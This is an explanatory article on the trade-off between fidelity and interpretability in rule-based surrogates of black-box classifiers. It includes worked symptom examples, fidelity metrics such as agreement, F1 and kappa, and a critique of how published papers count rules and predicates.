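# Fidelity and interpretability in rule-based surrogates of black-box classifiers

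## What a rule-based surrogate is, and why fidelity costs rules

A rule-based surrogate is a set of if-then rules that imitates a classifier whose workings people cannot read. A classifier is a program that takes a description of a case, such as a patient or a loan application, and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "high risk" or "low risk". The entries in the description are its features, and one case with its features is an instance. Some classifiers are short enough to write on an index card. Others, such as a neural network with many layers or a random forest, which takes a vote among hundreds of decision trees, contain far more numbers than anyone could follow. Researchers call such a classifier a black box because anyone with access can enter an instance and see the label it returns, but nobody can tell why by reading the classifier itself.

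People want surrogates because they have to act on the outputs of black-box models. In *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models*, Lakkaraju and Caruana (2017) consider judges and doctors, who need some understanding of how a model behaves before they can tell when to rely on it and where it may be biased.

To build a surrogate, one runs the black box on a collection of instances and trains a readable model to predict the labels it returns, rather than the real outcomes. The surrogate's fidelity is the share of instances on which it gives the same label as the black box. A surrogate with high fidelity to a bad classifier should repeat that classifier's mistakes.

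The idea dates from the 1990s. Earlier methods extracted rules from neural networks by searching for them. Craven and Shavlik's *Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks* (1994) instead treated rule extraction as a learning problem, using the fact that a network can label any number of made-up instances. Their *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* then introduced TREPAN, an algorithm that grows a decision tree to copy a network. An ordinary tree learner runs short of data near the bottom of the tree, where each branch holds only a few training examples. TREPAN generates new instances that belong in the branch and labels them with the network, so that it considers at least 1,000 instances before choosing a test. To choose which branch to expand next, it multiplies the share of instances that reach each open branch by the share of those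 that the tree still gets wrong, and picks the branch with the highest product.

TREPAN needs only the network's outputs, so it would work on other opaque classifiers too. On four data sets, its trees matched the networks' predictions on 85.7% to 95.9% of test instances. Fidelity already conflicted with readability in this early work. In some domains a close copy of the network might take a very large tree, so Craven and Shavlik capped the trees at 15 internal nodes (points where the tree tests something).

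### Global surrogates, local surrogates and readable replacements

TREPAN's trees are global surrogates, meaning that each tree approximates the black box over all inputs. A local surrogate approximates it only near a single instance. The best-known method for making one is LIME, which fits a small linear model around the instance. Local surrogates are easier to fit, since a complicated function can look simple over a small region. Yao, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Adaptive Inference*, warn that a global surrogate may smooth away regions where the black box behaves unusually. But a set of local surrogates does not replace a global one. Lakkaraju and Caruana object that such a set leaves it unclear which local model applies to which part of the input space, and Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, point out that anyone relying on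 local explanations has to check every prediction separately.

A hospital could also replace the black box with a rule set trained on real outcomes. The same learning algorithm can produce either this rule set or a surrogate, and the only difference in training is whether the labels are real outcomes or the black box's predictions. The replacement rules are the decision procedure, so a reader can see how each decision is made. With a surrogate, the decisions still come from the black box, and the reader gets the wrong account of every instance on which the two disagree. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, follow the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin in preferring the readable replacement where it is good enough. They keep surrogates and other after-the-fact explanations for the many cases where the complex model predicts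 better.

### Three ways to write the same rules

Suppose two rules copy a black box that sorts patients into high and low risk:

- If age is at least 50 and the patient smokes, then high risk.
- If age is at least 50 and the patient does not exercise, then high risk.

Everyone whom no rule covers gets the default label, "low risk". Each single condition, such as "age is at least 50", is a predicate, and a rule joins predicates with "and". This format is a decision set. The order of the rules makes no difference, and each rule is true on its own. A 60-year-old smoker who never exercises satisfies both rules, which does no harm here because both assign the same label. (Where overlapping rules assign different labels, the set needs some way to break the tie.)

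The same classifier as a decision list:

- If age is below 50, then low risk;
- else if the patient smokes, then high risk;
- else if the patient exercises, then low risk;
- else high risk.

The list uses three predicates where the set used four, but its lines can no longer be read on their own. For example, "If the patient exercises, then low risk" is false of a 60-year-old smoker who exercises. Lakkaraju and Caruana criticize decision lists for this because the reader has to keep every earlier line in mind to understand a later one.

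As a decision tree, the classifier first tests age and labels patients under 50 "low risk". It then tests whether the remaining patients smoke. Smokers are labeled "high risk", and a test of exercise determines the label for non-smokers. The tree has three tests and four leaves. Each path from the top to a leaf is a rule, so anyone can turn a tree into a decision set. *Interpretable DNFs* (2025) shows that a tree of depth k becomes, for each label, a set of rules with at most k predicates each. Converting rules into a tree can require greater depth, since some rule sets with two predicates per rule do not fit into any tree of depth two.

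All three versions label every patient the same way, so they have the same fidelity to any black box. Lakkaraju and Caruana note that rule formats in general have the same expressive power but differ in how compactly they express a given thing. A form that is easier to read can also be harder to learn. *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (2020) cites a proof that, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can always learn classifiers made of just three rules in that form. Rewriting them as one long conjunction makes efficient learning possible but makes them harder to read.

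### A worked example with ten symptoms

Suppose a black box flags a patient when at least 5 of 10 yes/no symptoms are present, and that all 1,024 possible combinations of symptoms are equally likely. The formula is simple, but the surrogate's author does not know it and sees only the black box's labels.

The simplest surrogate has no rules and gives every combination the default label "flag". The black box flags 638 of the 1,024 combinations, so this surrogate has a fidelity of 62.3%. Suppose we add one rule, which is not to flag the 256 combinations where symptoms 1 and 2 are both absent. The black box leaves 163 of these unflagged and flags the other 93, so the surrogate gains 163 agreements and loses 93. The total rises by 70, to 708, or 69.1%. No other single rule added to this default gives higher fidelity.

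Each added rule raises fidelity, but by less than the one before. Two rules of three predicates each ("symptoms 1, 2 and 3 all absent" and "symptoms 4, 5 and 6 all absent", both leading to "do not flag") match the classifier on 762 cases. A third rule of the same kind, on symptoms 7, 8 and 9, raises the total to 802, or 78.3% fidelity. The three rules use nine predicates in total, which most people would still call readable.

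If every rule assigns "flag" and the default is "do not flag", a surrogate that matches the black box exactly must have 252 rules. Consider a patient with exactly five symptoms. Some rule has to cover this patient, and it must require all five symptoms. If it left one out, it would also cover a patient who has only the other four, whom the black box does not flag. Each group of five symptoms therefore needs its own rule, and there are 252 such groups. With 5 predicates per rule, the surrogate has 1,260 predicates in all. Making "flag" the default and writing rules for "do not flag" reduces the number of rules to 210, but each has 6 predicates, so the total is still 1,260.

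Many black boxes are monotone, meaning that an extra symptom can never remove a flag, and no monotone function needs more rules than the majority rule does. Blais and Tan (2013), in *Approximating Boolean functions with depth-2 circuits*, cite a theorem of W. V. Quine that puts the maximum for ten symptoms at 252 rules, all of which the majority rule needs. They also report that when the number of symptoms, n, is large, approximation takes far fewer rules than an exact match. The exact rule count grows almost as fast as 2 to the power n, while for any fixed share of permitted errors, a count that grows roughly like 2 to the power of the square root of n is enough.

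Eliminating a surrogate's last few errors can require many more rules. In *On DNF approximators for monotone Boolean functions*, Blais, Håstad and colleagues construct a function with two groups of features that returns "yes" when at least one feature from each group is present. With 10 features in one group and 50 in the other, exact imitation takes 500 rules, one for each pair. Their approximation takes 59 rules and is wrong on only 511 of about 1.15 quintillion feature combinations. Correcting those errors adds 441 rules. Real data will rarely be so lopsided, but the number of rules added need not be proportional to the fidelity gained.

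A surrogate can also be a linear score, which gives each symptom a weight, adds up the weights of the symptoms present and compares the sum with a threshold. Ten equal weights and a threshold of five copy the ten-symptom black box perfectly. The table compares the rule sets above with linear scores that count only some of the symptoms, each with its best threshold.

| Predicates or weights | Rule set: agreements out of 1,024 | Linear score: agreements out of 1,024 |
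|---|---|---|
| 0 | 638 (62.3%), no rules | 638 (62.3%) |
| 2 | 708 (69.1%), 1 rule | 708 (69.1%) |
| 6 | 762 (74.4%), 2 rules | 828 (80.9%) |
| 9 | 802 (78.3%), 3 rules | 898 (87.7%) |
| 10 | – | 1,024 (100%) |
| 1,260 | 1,024 (100%), 252 rules | – |

A better search might improve on the rule sets with six and nine predicates, but it could not reduce the exact rule set to anywhere near ten predicates.

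Other forms are intermediate in size or even larger. Each path through an exact decision tree must continue until five symptoms are found present or six absent, so the tree needs 461 tests, whatever their order. A decision diagram is a tree whose branches can merge again. Here 30 tests are enough, because branches with the same counts of present and absent symptoms can merge. Vidal and Ferry name conditions on counts as a typical case where diagrams stay small and trees become very large. TREPAN allowed tests of the form "at least m of these n conditions", so one such test would be enough, although Craven and Shavlik would have counted it as ten symbols.

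The number of rules needed for a given fidelity therefore depends on the surrogate's form, and how compact a form is depends on how well it matches the particular black box. A linear score is not always the most compact. If a black box flags patients who have symptoms 1 and 2, or symptoms 3 and 4, then two rules with four predicates in total copy it perfectly, and no linear score can. The weights of 1 and 2 would have to reach the threshold together, as would those of 3 and 4, so the four weights would total at least twice the threshold. But the weights of 1 and 3 would have to fall short of it, as would those of 2 and 4, so the same total would also have to be less than twice the threshold, which is impossible.

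Fidelity also depends on the learner, even when the form of the surrogate is fixed. Suppose that a learner of decision sets tries only rules with two predicates and only pairs of symptoms that it has not used yet. Its second rule ("symptoms 3 and 4 both absent") brings it to 728 agreements. Two rules of three predicates, which a decision set also allows but this learner never tries, reached 762.

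Bastani and colleagues found the same effect with real black boxes. They extracted decision trees of many sizes from a random forest that predicts diabetes risk and from a program that balances a pole on a moving cart. Like TREPAN, their algorithm generates fresh instances for each branch and labels them with the black box. At every size, its trees matched the black box more closely than those produced by CART, a standard tree learner, or by an older tree-copying method. Since all three methods produce trees, the higher fidelity came from the better learner rather than the form of the surrogate. However, Bastani and colleagues were testing their own method, and on two tasks.

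### How to read a trade-off curve

A trade-off curve plots the fidelity a method reaches against the complexity it is allowed, counted in rules, predicates or tests. Vidal and Ferry give the usual formula, in which the learner picks the surrogate g that minimizes L(g, h) + λR(g), where L measures how far g departs from the black box h, R measures how complex g is, and λ sets the weight on complexity. A high λ yields a short surrogate that disagrees with h on many inputs, and lowering λ raises fidelity but adds rules. Other methods set a hard limit on the number of rules and maximize fidelity under it. With either approach, each run gives one point, so drawing a curve takes many runs.

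One curve dominates another if it is at least as high at every level of complexity and higher at some. In the table, the linear scores dominate the rule sets. Dominance is the result to hope for in a comparison, because a reader with any amount of patience should then prefer the same method, so long as the measure of complexity is a fair one. (Whether a weight in a sum is as easy to read as a predicate in a rule is open to dispute, and the table simply treats them as equal.)

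The curves of fidelity against number of rules often cross for different methods. For example, method A might reach 80% fidelity with 5 rules but never get past 84%, while method B has only 70% at 5 rules but reaches 92% at 30. A is better for a doctor who will look at five rules, and B is better for an auditor who has an afternoon to read thirty. Neither method is better overall, and averaging over each curve would hide the fact that the choice depends on how many rules the user will read.

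A single point per method is therefore weak evidence about which method is better. Suppose we know only that A reached 80% fidelity with 5 rules and B reached 92% with 30. These figures are consistent with the crossing curves just described, but also with A reaching 95% with 30 rules, or B reaching 85% with 5. If one method gets higher fidelity with fewer rules, we can conclude that it is better, but only for budgets between the two rule counts. Bastani and colleagues report higher fidelity than CART's on all twelve further problems they tried, with one pair of numbers for each. This is good evidence that their learner is better at the sizes they used, but weaker evidence about other sizes than the full curves they drew for the diabetes and cart problems.

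The best fidelity attainable on a fixed set of instances cannot fall as the rule budget grows. The budget is an upper limit, so every surrogate that fits within ten rules also fits within eleven.

Learned surrogates carry no such guarantee, for two reasons. One is weak search. The learner that tries only fresh pairs of symptoms agrees with the black box on 728 of the 1,024 symptom combinations after two rules, but on only 714 if it must add a third ("symptoms 5 and 6 both absent"). Agreement falls because the third rule is a bad one and the learner has no criterion for stopping at two. Sampling error plays no part, since the count covers every combination.

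The other reason is overfitting. The learner is trained on a sample of the black box's behavior, and once it has captured the broad pattern, further rules start to fit chance features of the sample. Fidelity on the training instances keeps rising while fidelity on new ones stalls or drops. Bastani and colleagues had this problem in their larger trees, whose deep branches have little data, and they report that their fresh instances greatly reduced it. When fidelity in a published curve falls as rules are added, the cause is probably the learner or the sample. Anyone using the method can keep a smaller surrogate from before the drop, which is also more faithful.

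## How fidelity is measured

The fidelity on a trade-off curve is usually the share of matching labels, or agreement rate. For a black box h, a surrogate g and N instances x₁ to x_N,

agreement rate = (1/N) Σ 1[g(xᵢ) = h(xᵢ)],

where 1[…] equals 1 if the two labels match and 0 if they do not. Lakkaraju and Caruana use this measure in their experiments. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of methods for evaluating explanations, lists studies as far back as 1995 that compare a surrogate's outputs with the black box's.

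Accuracy has the same formula, with the real outcome yᵢ in place of h(xᵢ). Suppose a black box chooses between two labels and labels 850 of 1,000 patients correctly, and a surrogate agrees with it on 900. On the other 100 patients the surrogate gives the opposite label, so it is right exactly when the black box is wrong. If the black box labels all 100 of these patients correctly, the surrogate labels 750 of the 1,000 correctly. If all 100 are among the black box's 150 mistakes, the surrogate labels 950 correctly. A surrogate with 90% fidelity to this black box can therefore have any accuracy from 75% to 95%. If it disagrees with the black box's correct and incorrect labels at the same rate, its accuracy is 78%.

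The surrogate with 95% accuracy would be the better predictor, but it describes the black box no better than the one with 75%, because each surrogate's predictions differ from the black box's for 100 patients.

When the black box is very accurate, fidelity and accuracy cannot drift far apart. *Explainable AI*, a review of applications to brain imaging, notes that high fidelity to an accurate model implies high accuracy. If both figures are 95%, for instance, the surrogate must be right at least 90% of the time. A close copy of a mediocre model is a different matter. On a prostate cancer data set, Bastani and colleagues extracted a tree that scored 0.900 for fidelity to a random forest, while the forest itself scored only 0.749 against the real outcomes. (Both figures are F1 scores, which the next part defines.)

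### When one label is rare

If a black box flags 100 of 1,000 patients, a surrogate that never flags anyone matches it on the other 900. The surrogate's agreement rate is 90%, although it reproduces none of the flags.

The F1 score exposes this. It is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of the surrogate's flags that the black box also gives, and recall, the share of the black box's flags that the surrogate reproduces. It equals 2a / (2a + b + c), where a is the number of patients both models flag, b the number only the surrogate flags and c the number only the black box flags. For "never flag", a and b are 0 and c is 100, so F1 is 0.

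Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement, p_o, with the agreement p_e that two classifiers would reach if they gave out their labels independently, each keeping its own share of flags:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The black box leaves 90% of patients unflagged and the rule "never flag" leaves all of them unflagged, so the agreement expected by chance, p_e, is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. The observed agreement is also 0.9, so kappa is 0.

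The table adds two other surrogates that also agree with the black box on exactly 900 patients.

| Surrogate | Flags shared with the black box | Extra flags | Agreement rate | F1 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never flag | 0 | 0 | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| Cautious | 50 | 50 | 90% | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Generous | 80 | 80 | 90% | 0.62 | 0.56 |

F1 and kappa also have weaknesses. F1 depends on which label is treated as positive. If that label is "not flagged", the surrogate that never flags anyone scores 0.95. Bastani and colleagues use F1 for all their two-label problems. This makes sense for their diabetes data, because only 11.8% of patients have the disease. If their forest flagged the same share, a surrogate with no rules could agree with it on 88.2% of patients.

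*The Prediction Advantage* (2017) argues that kappa suits a comparison of two raters but not of a classifier with the truth, because the classifier and the truth do not play symmetric roles. This argument favors using kappa to measure fidelity, which compares two classifiers. But *Robust performance metrics for imbalanced classification problems* (2024) shows that kappa is not robust when one label is rare. Suppose a surrogate flags 80% of the patients the black box flags and 5% of the rest. If the black box flags half of all patients, agreement is 87.5% and kappa is 0.75. If it flags one patient in a hundred, agreement rises to about 95% and kappa falls to 0.22, even though the 80% and 5% rates have not changed. It is therefore safest to compare kappas only between surrogates of the same black box on the same data.

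Agreement and kappa can also rank real results differently. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) compares two automatic classifiers that judge whether a language model's written reasoning is faithful. On one type of case, the two classifiers agreed 82.3% of the time, with a kappa of 0.35. On another type, agreement was lower (80.8%) but kappa was higher (0.42).

A simpler remedy is to report fidelity for each label separately. Moradi and Samwald (2020), in *Post-hoc explanation of black-box classifiers using confident itemsets*, take the instances that the black box assigns a given label and compute the share that the explanation labels the same way. The rule "never flag" then scores 100% on patients the black box leaves unflagged and 0% on those it flags, which shows that it is a poor surrogate.

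All of these measures compare only labels. If a black box puts a patient's risk at 51% and a surrogate puts it at 99%, both may label the patient "high risk" and count as agreeing. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), which looks for simple surrogates of neural networks that predict from tables, therefore sets several tests. The surrogate's probabilities must correlate with the network's at 0.85 or more, and the kappa between their labels must be at least 0.8. Both figures are calculated on held-out data and averaged over 49 data sets.

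### Agreement rate and "disagreement"

Lakkaraju and Caruana report agreement rates, but the method they introduce, called BETA, optimizes a different quantity, which they call disagreement. Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2019), in *Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models*, keep it for MUSE, a later version of the method. Both versions learn two-level decision sets, in which outer conditions mark out regions and each region has its own rules. For this measure, an outer condition and an inner one simply join into a single rule. If rule i assigns the label cᵢ, then

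disagreement = Σᵢ (number of instances that satisfy rule i and for which h(x) ≠ cᵢ).

Disagreement is a sum over rules, so an instance that satisfies two wrong rules counts twice. An instance that satisfies one wrong rule and one right one counts once, even if the tie-break picks the right label. An instance that no rule covers never counts, whatever its default label, so a surrogate with no rules has a disagreement of zero.

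In the text of the MUSE paper, Lakkaraju and colleagues describe disagreement as the number of instances on which the surrogate's label differs from the black box's. Their table of metrics instead counts each rule's errors separately and adds them up. Their proof that the method comes within a guaranteed factor of the best solution also uses this sum, and relies on each new rule adding its own errors to the total.

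The two definitions can rank surrogates differently. Consider five patients:

| Patient | Age at least 50 | Smokes | Black box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | high risk |
| 2 | no | yes | high risk |
| 3 | yes | yes | low risk |
| 4 | no | no | low risk |
| 5 | no | no | low risk |

Surrogate A has two rules, "if age is at least 50, then high risk" and "if the patient smokes, then high risk". Surrogate B has only the rule about smoking. Patients not covered by any rule get a default label. As in BETA and MUSE, this is the label that the black box gives most often to those patients, which is "low risk" for both surrogates.

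Surrogate A mislabels only patient 3, so it agrees with the black box on four of the five patients. Its disagreement is 2 because patient 3 satisfies both rules. Surrogate B mislabels patient 3 through its rule and patient 1 through its default, so it agrees on only three patients. Its disagreement is 1 because the default's error on patient 1 does not count. A therefore scores better than B on agreement rate but worse on disagreement. A surrogate with no rules would call everyone low risk and agree on three patients, with a disagreement of 0.

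BETA and MUSE also reward cover and penalize overlap, which makes such results less likely. Lakkaraju and Caruana report that 95% to 98% of instances satisfy at least one rule and that overlap is 1% to 2%, so the two measures should differ by no more than a few percentage points. The gap could be much larger for a surrogate with two or three rules that leave most instances uncovered.

### The choice of instances

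An agreement rate also depends on the instances used to compute it. Training instances inflate it the most, because an overfitted surrogate agrees with the black box more often on them than on new instances.

Testing on held-out instances removes the advantage a surrogate has on the instances it was trained on. Bastani and colleagues score their trees on held-out data and report medians over 20 random splits. Repeating the split matters because their diabetes test set has only 174 patients. At the overall rate, about 20 of them would have diabetes, and a few errors on those patients could change F1 considerably. *REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) also uses held-out data and reports a fidelity of 0.921 for a tree of depth three that imitates XGBoost, an ensemble of decision trees, in predicting whether people earn more than $50,000 a year.

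Lakkaraju and Caruana define agreement over "instances in the data" and do not specify whether the surrogate was trained on them. The MUSE paper uses nearly the same wording and describes setting aside only the 5% of the data used for tuning. Some of the published agreement may therefore come from fitting the training instances. Moradi and Samwald trained their black boxes on one part of each data set and built explanations for predictions on the other part. This shows how well an explanation describes the black box on data new to the black box, but testing the surrogate requires data that are also new to the surrogate.

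Synthetic instances, like those TREPAN generates, are a third option, but it is difficult to decide which ones to generate. *A Quantitative Evaluation of Global, Rule-Based Explanations of Post-Hoc, Model Agnostic Methods* (Vilone and Longo, 2021) describes REFNE, a rule-extraction method that creates extra training instances by picking each feature's value at random across its range, so that the instances spread over the whole input space. Moradi and Samwald object to random changes of this kind because such changes can produce combinations of values that no real record contains.

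The choice of test inputs can reverse the ranking of two surrogates. For the black box that flags patients with at least 5 of 10 symptoms, the surrogate with three rules of three predicates each has 78.3% fidelity if all 1,024 combinations of symptoms are equally likely, and "never flag" has 37.7%. If each symptom is instead present in one patient in five, independently of the others, the black box flags only 3.3% of patients. The three rules then have 90.2% fidelity, but "never flag" has 96.7%. Equally likely combinations are the better test for someone who wants to know what the black box would do with an unusual patient, while realistic frequencies are better for someone who wants to know how often the surrogate will mislead them at the clinic.

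Local surrogates nearly always need synthetic instances, because few real records lie close to any given instance. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) draws 50,000 samples within a fixed radius of the instance and measures the typical gap between the black box's probabilities and the surrogate's. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) uses R², the proportion of variance in the black box's predictions that the surrogate explains. Neither measure converts into an agreement rate, and both depend on how far the samples extend from the instance.

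A surrogate that agrees perfectly with the black box on a finite sample may still disagree with it on other inputs. Vidal and Ferry distinguish the usual surrogates, which have to match the black box only on a finite set of instances, from methods that force the surrogate to give the same output as the black box for every possible input in the domain of interest.

### What the default label contributes

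Agreements from the default label count toward fidelity just as agreements from rules do, but the only reason the reader gets for a default label is that no rule applied. The ten-symptom surrogate with three rules agrees with the black box on 802 of 1,024 combinations. Its rules cover 338 combinations and match the black box on 251 of them (74%). The default label, "flag", covers the other 686 and matches on 551 (80%), which is more than two-thirds of all agreements.

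The rules still help, since fidelity would be 62.3% without them. But a reader who sees "78.3% fidelity" above a list of three rules will probably assume that the rules account for most of it. Reporting cover and separate agreement rates for covered and uncovered instances would correct that impression. BETA's rules cover 95% to 98% of instances, so the default label can supply at most 5 percentage points of the agreement rate.

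However, cover does not allow a fair comparison with decision lists. Lakkaraju and Caruana give these lists perfect cover by design, because the final "else" line catches every remaining instance. That line works like a default label, so a list could have perfect cover even if most of its labels came from the last line.

Some recent work handles uncovered instances more openly. *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (2026) proposes a rule-based surrogate with no default label. When no rule covers an instance, the surrogate reports the failure, which triggers an update of the rules. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) reports coverage on test data alongside fidelity, number of rules and rule length. On Cora, a network of documents linked by citations, its rules reach 90.7% fidelity with 77 rules, compared with 78.6%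 and 318 rules for an earlier method. However, the predicates in these rules record which features appear in an explanation computed from the black box's own prediction. Applying the rules to a new document therefore requires running the black box first, so the 90.7% is not directly comparable with the fidelity of a surrogate that uses only the input.

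## How rules and predicates are counted

A trade-off curve plots fidelity against complexity, and there are several ways to count complexity. The differences are easiest to see on a small example. Here is a two-level decision set for a black box that sorts patients into high and low risk (BMI is body mass index):

- If age is at least 50 and the patient does not exercise:
  - Rule 1: if the patient smokes, then high risk.
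  - Rule 2: if BMI is at least 30 and age is at least 70, then high risk.
  - Rule 3: if the patient does not smoke and BMI is below 30, then low risk.
- If age is below 50:
  - Rule 4: if the patient smokes and BMI is at least 30, then high risk.
  - Rule 5: if the patient does not smoke, then low risk.

The two outer if-clauses are the subspace descriptors. Lakkaraju and colleagues score MUSE's surrogates with the following measures, which Lakkaraju and Caruana had defined for BETA.

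| Measure | What it counts | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Rules, each with a descriptor, an inner condition and a label | 5 |
| Width | Predicates in one descriptor or one inner condition | 1 or 2 |
| Maximum width | The largest of these widths | 2 |
| Total predicates | Width of the descriptor plus width of the inner condition, added up over all rules | 16 |
| Average predicates per rule | Total predicates divided by size | 3.2 |
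| Number of descriptors | Different outer if-clauses | 2 |
| Feature overlap | Features that a descriptor shares with an inner condition, added up over all such pairs | 2 |

The total is 16, although only 11 predicates appear on the page, because a descriptor's predicates count once for each rule under it. The first descriptor has two predicates and three rules, so it contributes six. An ordinary decision set with the same five rules written out in full would also score 16, so writing each descriptor only once does not improve a two-level set's score on this measure.

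Maximum width counts the predicates in a rule's descriptor and inner condition separately. It is 2 here, even though rules 2 and 3 each have four predicates in total. Lakkaraju and colleagues limit maximum width to 7 in their experiments, which allows a rule to have up to 14 predicates.

Feature overlap is meant to keep the descriptors that define regions distinct from the rules inside those regions. Only rule 2 breaks this separation, by testing age again. It adds 2 to the score because both descriptors mention age and the formula pairs every inner condition with every descriptor, including the other region's.

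Counting rules and counting total predicates can rank two surrogates differently. In *Computing Optimal Decision Sets with SAT*, Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2020) argue that the number of rules is the wrong measure, since three rules of 100 conditions each are probably harder to understand than five rules of 20. They instead count literals (their word for predicates on yes/no features) and add one per rule for the label, which gives 303 for the three rules and 105 for the five.

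The choice between counting rules and counting literals also affects which rules a learner returns. In *Optimal Decision Lists using SAT* (2020), Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues compare decision sets that fit their training data perfectly. The sets with the fewest rules had 32.7 literals on average, and those with the fewest literals had 23.3. A learner can also minimize rules first and literals second. *A Scalable Two Stage Approach to Computing Optimal Decision Sets* (2021) reports that this approach produces sets of almost the same size as minimizing literals directly, but is much slower. This approach solved 398 of 1,065 benchmark problems within the time limit, while the paper's own method for minimizing literals solved 800.

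The number of predicates in a condition depends on how a predicate is defined. "Age is at least 30 and below 50" counts as two predicates if each one compares a feature with a single value. It counts as one if the researchers have already cut age into intervals and turned each interval into a yes/no feature, as Yu and colleagues do.

### Cover and overlap

A surrogate with no rules scores zero on every measure in the table. Complexity therefore needs to be reported with cover, the number of instances that satisfy at least one rule, which measures how much the rules describe. The rules in the example leave out everyone aged 50 or over who exercises, among others.

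Rule overlap measures ambiguity. A 75-year-old smoker with a BMI of 32 who does not exercise satisfies both rule 1 and rule 2. Both rules assign the same label, but the reader gets two different reasons for it. When overlapping rules assign different labels, the rules alone do not determine the prediction.

Suppose that among 100 patients, 70 satisfy exactly one rule, 10 satisfy both rules 1 and 2, and 20 satisfy none. Cover is 80. Rule overlap is 20, because the formula sums over ordered pairs of rules and so counts each of the 10 shared patients twice, once for (1, 2) and once for (2, 1). Lakkaraju and colleagues describe the measure as the number of additional rationales beyond the first, which would be 10. The difference is larger for patients who satisfy more rules, since a patient who satisfies three adds 6 under the formula and 2 under the description.

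A decision list always gets perfect scores on cover and overlap, however well it is written. Each line applies only where all earlier lines fail, so no instance can fall under two lines, and the final "else" catches whatever is left. Suppose a list's first three conditions are "age is below 50", "the patient smokes" and "the patient exercises". A 40-year-old smoker who exercises meets all three, but rule overlap is zero because the first line has already labeled the patient. Cover and overlap can distinguish a clear decision set from a muddled one, but a list's perfect scores are not evidence that it is clearer than a set.

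### One table, two rankings

*Interpretable Decision Sets* (Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec, 2016), which introduced IDS, counts differently. It compared four rule learners on the records of about 150,000 patients with one of six diseases. The resulting models were classifiers trained on the actual diagnoses, not surrogates, but the same measures apply. IDS and the older CN2 learn decision sets, while BDL and CBA (Classification Based on Associations) learn decision lists.

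| Method | Format | Rules | Average rule length | Uncovered | Overlap | Diseases with a rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDS | Set | 12 | 3.17 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 6 of 6 |
| BDL | List | 11 | 8.46 | 0.18 | 0 | 4 of 6 |
| CBA | List | 32 | 8.60 | 0.14 | 0 | 6 of 6 |
| CN2 | Set | 38 | 9.78 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 6 of 6 |

Here, patients who match only a list's final "else" line count as uncovered, so BDL covers fewer patients than IDS (82% against 87%). Under the convention of the 2017 and 2019 papers, BDL would cover every patient and IDS would still cover 87%. The final column also excludes the "else" line, and it shows that BDL's list has no rule for two rare blood cancers, which the other measures do not show.

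The rule lengths depend on another convention. Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec define the length of a rule in a decision list as its own predicates plus those of every earlier rule. If rule j has ℓⱼ written predicates and the list has n rules, then

average length = (1/n) Σⱼ (n − j + 1) ℓⱼ.

The first rule's predicates count n times and the last rule's count once. For rules in a decision set, only the written predicates count.

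The effect is clear in two small models that the paper prints side by side, a decision set and a decision list learned from the same medical data. The set has 7 rules with 18 written predicates, an average of 2.6 per rule. The list, excluding its final "else", has 6 rules with 10 written predicates, an average of 1.7 per rule. Under cumulative counting, the list's rules have lengths of 3, 4, 6, 8, 9 and 10, and their average of 6.7 is much higher than the set's.

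How many predicates did BDL's list have on the page? The paper does not report this, but arithmetic on its published table gives limits. Eleven rules with an average cumulative length of 8.46 have a total of about 93. If all the rules have the same written length ℓ, then

ℓ × (1 + 2 + … + 11) = 66ℓ = 93,

so ℓ is about 1.4.

If the rules can differ in length, the average could be as low as 1.27 or as high as 3.45 predicates per rule. One predicate in each of the 11 rules accounts for 66 of the 93, which leaves 27. An extra predicate adds 1 to the total if it is in the last rule and 11 if it is in the first. The list is therefore longest with 27 extra predicates in the last rule, for 38 across the 11 rules. It is shortest with two extra predicates in the first rule (adding 22) and one in the seventh (adding 5), for 14 across the 11 rules.

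IDS's set has 12 rules averaging 3.17 predicates each, or about 38 predicates in total. If the table follows its stated convention, BDL's list has no more written predicates than IDS's set and probably has far fewer. BDL's average number of written predicates per rule could exceed 3.17 only if its last rule had at least 22 predicates.

Arithmetic on the published table shows that the stated convention cannot have produced every entry. CBA's list has 32 rules. Even with one predicate in each, the cumulative lengths would run from 1 to 32 and average 16.5, but the table gives 8.60. That figure is most likely the ordinary average of the rules' lengths as written. According to the paper's introduction, IDS produces rules up to 63% shorter than those of decision-list methods, and its average of 3.17 is 63% below CBA's 8.60.

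The same may be true of BDL's 8.46. In that case, the printed list has about 93 predicates, and IDS has much shorter rules under either convention. The table alone doesn't show which reading is right, so it is weak evidence of how the two models' rules compare in length.

The overlap of 0.09 for IDS has a similar problem. The paper defines overlap as an average over all pairs of rules, and reports that the default label or the tie-break decided at most 22% of cases across its data sets. Since 13% of the patients are uncovered and get the default label, at most 9% can satisfy more than one rule. For the average to reach 0.09, every one of those patients would have to satisfy all 12 rules. The figure is more likely the share of patients who satisfy more than one rule.

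### For and against cumulative counting

Each line of a decision list after the first applies only when all the earlier lines have failed, so its full condition is longer than the one written. The third line of the printed list, "if BMI ≥ 0.2 and Age ≥ 60 then Diabetes", has two predicates as written but six when the failure of the first two lines is included. Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec also found that people who described a disease from a decision list often forgot the earlier rules.

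Cumulative counting is also consistent with the list's perfect overlap score. The lines of a list avoid overlap only because each one implicitly excludes the cases covered by the lines above it. If the overlap score reflects those exclusions, the predicate count should include the predicates in them.

On the other hand, someone who reads the list from top to bottom reads each line once, for a total of 10 predicates, while the cumulative lengths add up to 40. The cumulative average also penalizes the number of rules a second time, since the table already reports that number separately. When all n rules have the same written length, the average is (n + 1)/2 times that length, so adding more rules of the same length raises it.

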